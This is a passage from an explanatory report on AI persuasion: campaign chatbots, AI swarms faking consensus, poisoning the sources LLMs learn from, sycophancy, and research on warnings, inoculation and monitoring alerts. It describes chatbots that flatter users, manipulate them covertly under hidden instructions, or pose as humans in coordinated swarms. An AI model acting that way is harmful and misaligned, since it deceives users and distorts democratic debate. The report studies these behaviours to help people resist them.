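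The chatbot is also hard to scale. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the paid offer on Meta to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 persuaded voters, if people everywhere responded as the first 8,253 did. The YouTube campaign would reach 42 million people in a month and persuade 21,000 of them, or about 294,000 using the 14 per cent figure.

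Newer models have since proved more persuasive than campaign advertisements in the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, whereas the 2025 models had only matched them. If the chatbot's effect doubled, its cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $24 and $37, still well above $7. Cheaper computing would barely reduce this cost, because running the model cost only 5 cents per conversation and almost all the rest was spent on getting people to talk. The biggest change is that many more people now use chatbots for their own reasons.

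### What happens when people already use the assistant

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a campaign invites 1,000,000 people to talk to its chatbot and 2 per cent do. If the conversations move the vote by 3 percentage points, the campaign gains 600 votes:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 600

If 15 per cent of the effect lasts until election day, 90 votes remain. At $3.68 per conversation, the campaign would have spent about $73,600, or more than $800 for each remaining vote. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

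| Change to the example | Votes that last |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Effect rises from 3 to 5 points | 150 |
| Share that lasts rises from 15 per cent to a third | 200 |
| Share who converse rises from 2 to 20 per cent | 900 |
| All three | about 3,300 |

The pro-Carney chatbot in Canada achieved the higher effect, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a few weeks in the election experiments. Take-up of 20 per cent is also realistic for an assistant that people already use. Xinhua reported that in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary. Take-up therefore matters most in this example.

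However, a campaign cannot simply put its own arguments into another company's assistant, because that company decides how the assistant answers. A neutral answer might favour neither candidate, in which case neither would gain net votes, however many people asked. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories when the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested them that year.

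Campaigns have begun to look for ways to reach voters indirectly through language models. Xinhua reports that the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks what the models say about candidates and suggests how to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. If these efforts work, a campaign could reach voters by influencing the sources the models use, without persuading anyone to open the campaign's own chatbot. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how many votes this could change.

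### AI swarms and the limits of attention

Most of the experiments so far involve one AI talking to one person. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are more worried about swarms, which are large groups of AI-controlled accounts. Each account keeps its own identity and memory. The accounts pursue a shared goal but word their messages differently, adapt to how people respond, and work across platforms with little human supervision. *Science* published the article in January 2026.

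Their main concern is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, especially when those others seem independent. Suppose 40 people regularly post in a town's online forum, and 30 of them support a new housing estate while 10 oppose it. An operator who adds 30 convincing fake opponents can make it look as if residents oppose the estate by 40 to 30. None of the fake accounts has to be especially persuasive, so an experiment that tests one AI's arguments would not measure this effect.

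Schroeder and colleagues also explain why past failures may be a poor guide. The Russian operation of 2016 depended on human staff, and its posts reached few users. An AI swarm could test huge numbers of messages, drop those that fail, and stay in a community for years. It could also write text for language models to learn from. This is apparently the purpose of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Chatbots would then pass the material on to users who asked a question, so the campaign would not need to attract its own readers. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond, and note that people may become more sceptical or turn to outlets they trust.

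Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued the opposite in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They answer three common fears about AI:

- It will produce more misinformation. But there is already far more than anyone reads, and most of what people do read goes to a small group who look for it. Extra supply does not create extra demand.
- It will make misinformation more convincing. But propagandists could already write credible articles and edit photographs, and often a real picture with a false caption is enough.
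- It will tailor misinformation to each person. But tailoring has shown limited benefits, and the message still has to reach that person and get their attention.

The recorded operations mostly support this view. The Chinese campaigns produced a lot of material but got almost no response. Fish Food's posts did well when a popular account published them. DCWeekly doubled its output, but its articles were no more persuasive than before.

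But Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote before most of the experiments with conversational AI, and their point about demand is weaker when people ask an assistant for information themselves. A swarm could also reach an existing audience by replying to other people's posts, as the Zurich accounts did. Small communities are probably more vulnerable than national debates, because a few dozen accounts can look like a majority in a town forum but would go unnoticed among the millions of people discussing a presidential election.

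The two sides disagree mainly about whether fake accounts can win and keep real people's attention. Anthropic's case shows that they can get replies at scale, but not that the replies change opinions. No published study appears to have measured a swarm's effect on opinion in a real community. A realistic test would be hard to run ethically, because members would have to believe the accounts were human, and that deception ended the Zurich study.

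## Can people notice and resist AI influence?

People usually have to notice an AI's influence and want to resist it before they can do so, and even then they may fail. A shopper may not realise that a chatbot is steering her. A lonely man may know that his AI companion flatters him and enjoy it anyway. A voter who wants to resist a campaign's chatbot may still find its arguments convincing.

### Noticing the influence

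People often miss subtle influence. When Salvi and colleagues exposed shoppers to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. In the contests with expert persuaders, participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Open flattery seems easier to spot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock praise such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful". Others tested for it by rewording a question to see whether the answer changed, or by putting the same prompt to a different model. One user with a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them all.

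These accounts come from people who noticed something, so they can't show how many others missed it. The researchers also didn't check whether the users were right. A model that changes its answer when a user rewords the question may be tailoring its answer to the user, or it may just be inconsistent.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether people notice manipulation in *AI Watchdog*. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it described one hotel warmly and a rival in a single plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Participants could flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Overall, participants flagged only 4 per cent of the sycophantic messages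 and accepted the suggestions in those messages 77 per cent of the time.

Some participants may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to flag it. They may also have accepted some suggestions on their merits, which can't be ruled out because no group received the same suggestions without the manipulation. But the low flagging rate suggests that most people don't look for manipulation while busy with something else.

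### Wanting to resist

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which AI is reliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-focused version still gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic one.

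The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-focused version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. It also scored 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. People trusted the most sycophantic version about as much as the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no single right answer, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions given to the AI also changed its tone, and participants may have disliked that more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions of the AI, so sycophancy did no measurable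 harm in that task, although the emails may have been too easy to reveal any.

Some people want an agreeable AI. In a follow-up experiment to the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, 54.6 per cent of people chose the sycophantic chatbot from three unlabelled ones. Noshin and colleagues found about as much positive as negative feeling on Reddit about sycophancy and related behaviour, although they estimated this by counting words. Some users said that validation had helped them through trauma or isolation, so resisting it would mean giving up something they value.

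Other Reddit users tried to resist by telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or by asking neutral questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for. One user had learned to skim past the compliments, but that may not help much, because in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme. Instructions look more promising. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the accuracy-focused instructions reduced the share of replies that accepted the user's framing from 50 to 20 per cent. But users would have to write such instructions themselves, and they may like the resulting assistant less.

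### Labels that say "AI"

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although almost everyone believed the label.

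The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar result with a plain label. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added little information, since at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

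Labels can matter when the source is part of the evidence. Unlike an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it, a photograph of a flood is evidence of the flood only if someone took it there. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Studies of text do not all agree on whether people are less persuaded when they think the source is an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but such judgements are a poor measure of whether opinions change. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* offers more direct evidence from an experiment with 554 people, in which a language model reduced belief in COVID-19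 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

### Warnings about intent

Disclosing what the AI is trying to do works better. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved them 6.3 points, half as much as it moved people who saw no label. They also argued back more and judged the campaign's methods more harshly.

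Even a general warning may help people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. The warning reduced persuasion by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 60. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI as a whole.

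The 48 per cent figure averages the percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. In absolute terms, the warnings reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was about 8 points, so that would be a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two experiments differently, so "about half" is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

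Participants who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, which could exaggerate the measured benefit of the warning in both teams' experiments. This is somewhat less likely for Orchinik and Rand, because their outcome included a decision about a real donation, but it's still possible.

Warnings seem less effective against sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither had a detectable effect on how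 strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a benefit only if the interval excluded 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being right, the intervals for both warnings extend to about 0.2, so the warnings may still have a small benefit. Even so, changing the chatbot's behaviour had a much clearer effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts.

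The difference may arise because Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against most participants' opinions, so the warning gave people a reason to keep their views. A warning about sycophancy instead gives people a reason to doubt their own views. If this explanation is right, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure should have worked better on people who initially opposed the policy, but they found no sign that it did. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment also left most of the chatbot's influence intact, and presumably few shoppers had firm opinions about the books.

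### Inoculation and live alerts

Inoculation goes further than a warning by showing people weakened examples of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the effects of inoculation and forewarning on resistance to persuasion at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything.

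Recognising a technique doesn't always improve judgement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but not tell true content from false, unless a prompt reminded them to think about accuracy. The protection also fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that it could last a month after inoculation by text or video but faded faster after games, and that reminders helped preserve it.

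Most of this evidence concerns fixed messages such as headlines and videos. In the Paris experiment, some participants first read a briefing on five manipulative techniques, and others read the briefing and wrote an example of one technique. Neither approach significantly reduced how often participants followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. But each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

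Alerts during the conversation worked better. For another group, a second AI monitored the chat and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected manipulation. These people followed 53.7 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7 per cent in the group without protection. When participants had to type a reply to each alert before continuing, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Alerts did not make people flag more messages, so people may not need to identify manipulation themselves to resist it.

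Smith and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment with 488 Americans. Their chatbot gave advice with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards risky decisions. It moved the beliefs of unprotected participants by 15.3 points on a 0–100 scale. Other participants saw a notice after the third reply, along with tags that marked manipulative messages and could explain the tactic and hidden aim. Their beliefs moved by only 3.3 points.

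This protection relied on tags taken from the chatbot's secret plan, which named the tactic it was about to use. Nobody would have that plan in real life. When the researchers had a language model label tactics from the conversation alone, its labels barely matched those of two human judges, with agreement of 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, which suggests that the lack of a clear definition of manipulation is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. A second AI can probably catch crude manipulation like the hotel pitch, but may miss subtler kinds.

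None of these tests against conversational AI measured whether the protection lasted beyond the session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their disclosure might become less effective as people get used to it. Research on security warnings supports this concern, having found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

### Knowledge, friends and time limits

General knowledge seems to offer limited protection. In the Paris experiment, people who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more manipulative messages, but they followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. People who trusted AI more followed the suggestions more often. Gallegos and colleagues found that education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI did not significantly affect how people responded to AI labels. Older people, however, reacted less favourably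 to messages labelled AI-written than to those labelled human-written.

Orchinik and Rand call their warning "AI literacy", but people read it immediately before the conversation, so it is better evidence for timely reminders than for education. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, but they chose to use AI often, so experience may not be the reason.

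A friend could provide the opposing view that an AI leaves out. Anthropic advises users worried about sycophancy to talk to someone they trust, among other steps, according to Noshin and colleagues. No published experiment seems to have tested this advice. The closest evidence is that a second AI quickly reversed new conspiracy beliefs by rebutting the first AI. A friend may be less effective, because friends also tend to take the user's side and usually hear only one account of a quarrel. A friend can also help only if the user raises the subject, and some Reddit users feared that ChatGPT's validation was encouraging people to withdraw from their friends.

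Time limits are also largely untested. They could reduce heavy use, but the conversations that changed opinions or built attachment in the experiments lasted only minutes, so a limit of an hour a day would not have shortened them.

### Resisting a companion

A warning can disclose the position a campaign's chatbot is arguing for, and the user loses nothing by rejecting it. Resisting a companion is a different problem, partly because it may have no single aim to disclose. Its influence can come from months of agreement, advice on many small decisions, and the user consulting fewer people.

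Users also help shape their companions. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory may behave quite differently in its 500th conversation with a user than in its tenth, partly because of what the user has told it. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. But if it is right, users may find a companion's opinions convincing partly because those opinions grew out of their own, and gradual changes would be hard to notice.

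Wanting to resist may not be enough either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people wanted an AI more while liking it less. Someone in that position might decide to cut down and still go back, especially if the app urges them to stay when they say goodbye.

Warnings might help more by reducing how often people use a chatbot than by weakening the influence of each conversation. Both warnings about sycophancy made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. But they didn't reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and that feeling may be why many people value a companion. Nobody appears to have tested warnings on people who chose a companion and have used it for months, so there is much weaker evidence that people can resist a companion than that they can resist a single argument.

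### Changing the model

Developers can protect users who don't notice an AI's influence by changing how the AI behaves. For example, they can make it truthful, as in the conspiracy experiments, or neutral, as in the three-week trial. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could also offer several perspectives, or ask questions before taking the user's side.

One obstacle to resisting AI influence is that companies may have little commercial reason to make their models less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with users' stated views in 72 to 80 per cent of test questions, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Its ratings fell when it was made more independent and did not significantly improve when it was made more sycophantic. Companies may therefore also have little to gain from adding flattery.

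### What the laws require

Several governments now regulate AI companions or manipulative AI. The table lists the main rules relevant to influence. The Chinese entry describes the December 2025 draft.

| Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled. Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. |
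| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours. They also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. |
| The EU's AI Act | Since February 2025, it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Since August 2026, chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. |
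| China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 15, 2026 | The draft required AI disclosure, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and intervention when users show signs of dependence. It banned emotional manipulation. |

New York's Senate has also considered a bill, S9051B, to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

No published study appears to have measured how any of these laws has affected users, but the experiments give some idea of what to expect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran theirs in the week before the EU's disclosure rule took effect, using a label modelled on the rule. Their results suggest that the rule will barely reduce persuasion by chatbots that people already recognise as AI. A reminder after two or three hours would do little about short persuasive conversations, and neither would a daily time limit, though the reminder might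 help people who talk to a companion all evening. The experiments did not test whether the procedures for suicidal users save lives.

The EU's ban addresses manipulation directly, but it applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. A chatbot that moves a million voters by one point each may not harm any one of them enough for the ban to apply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on the EU's separate rules for political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. A similar rule could make campaigns disclose a chatbot's aims and instructions. Regulators would have to audit those disclosures, since an operator that wants to deceive users could misstate its aims.
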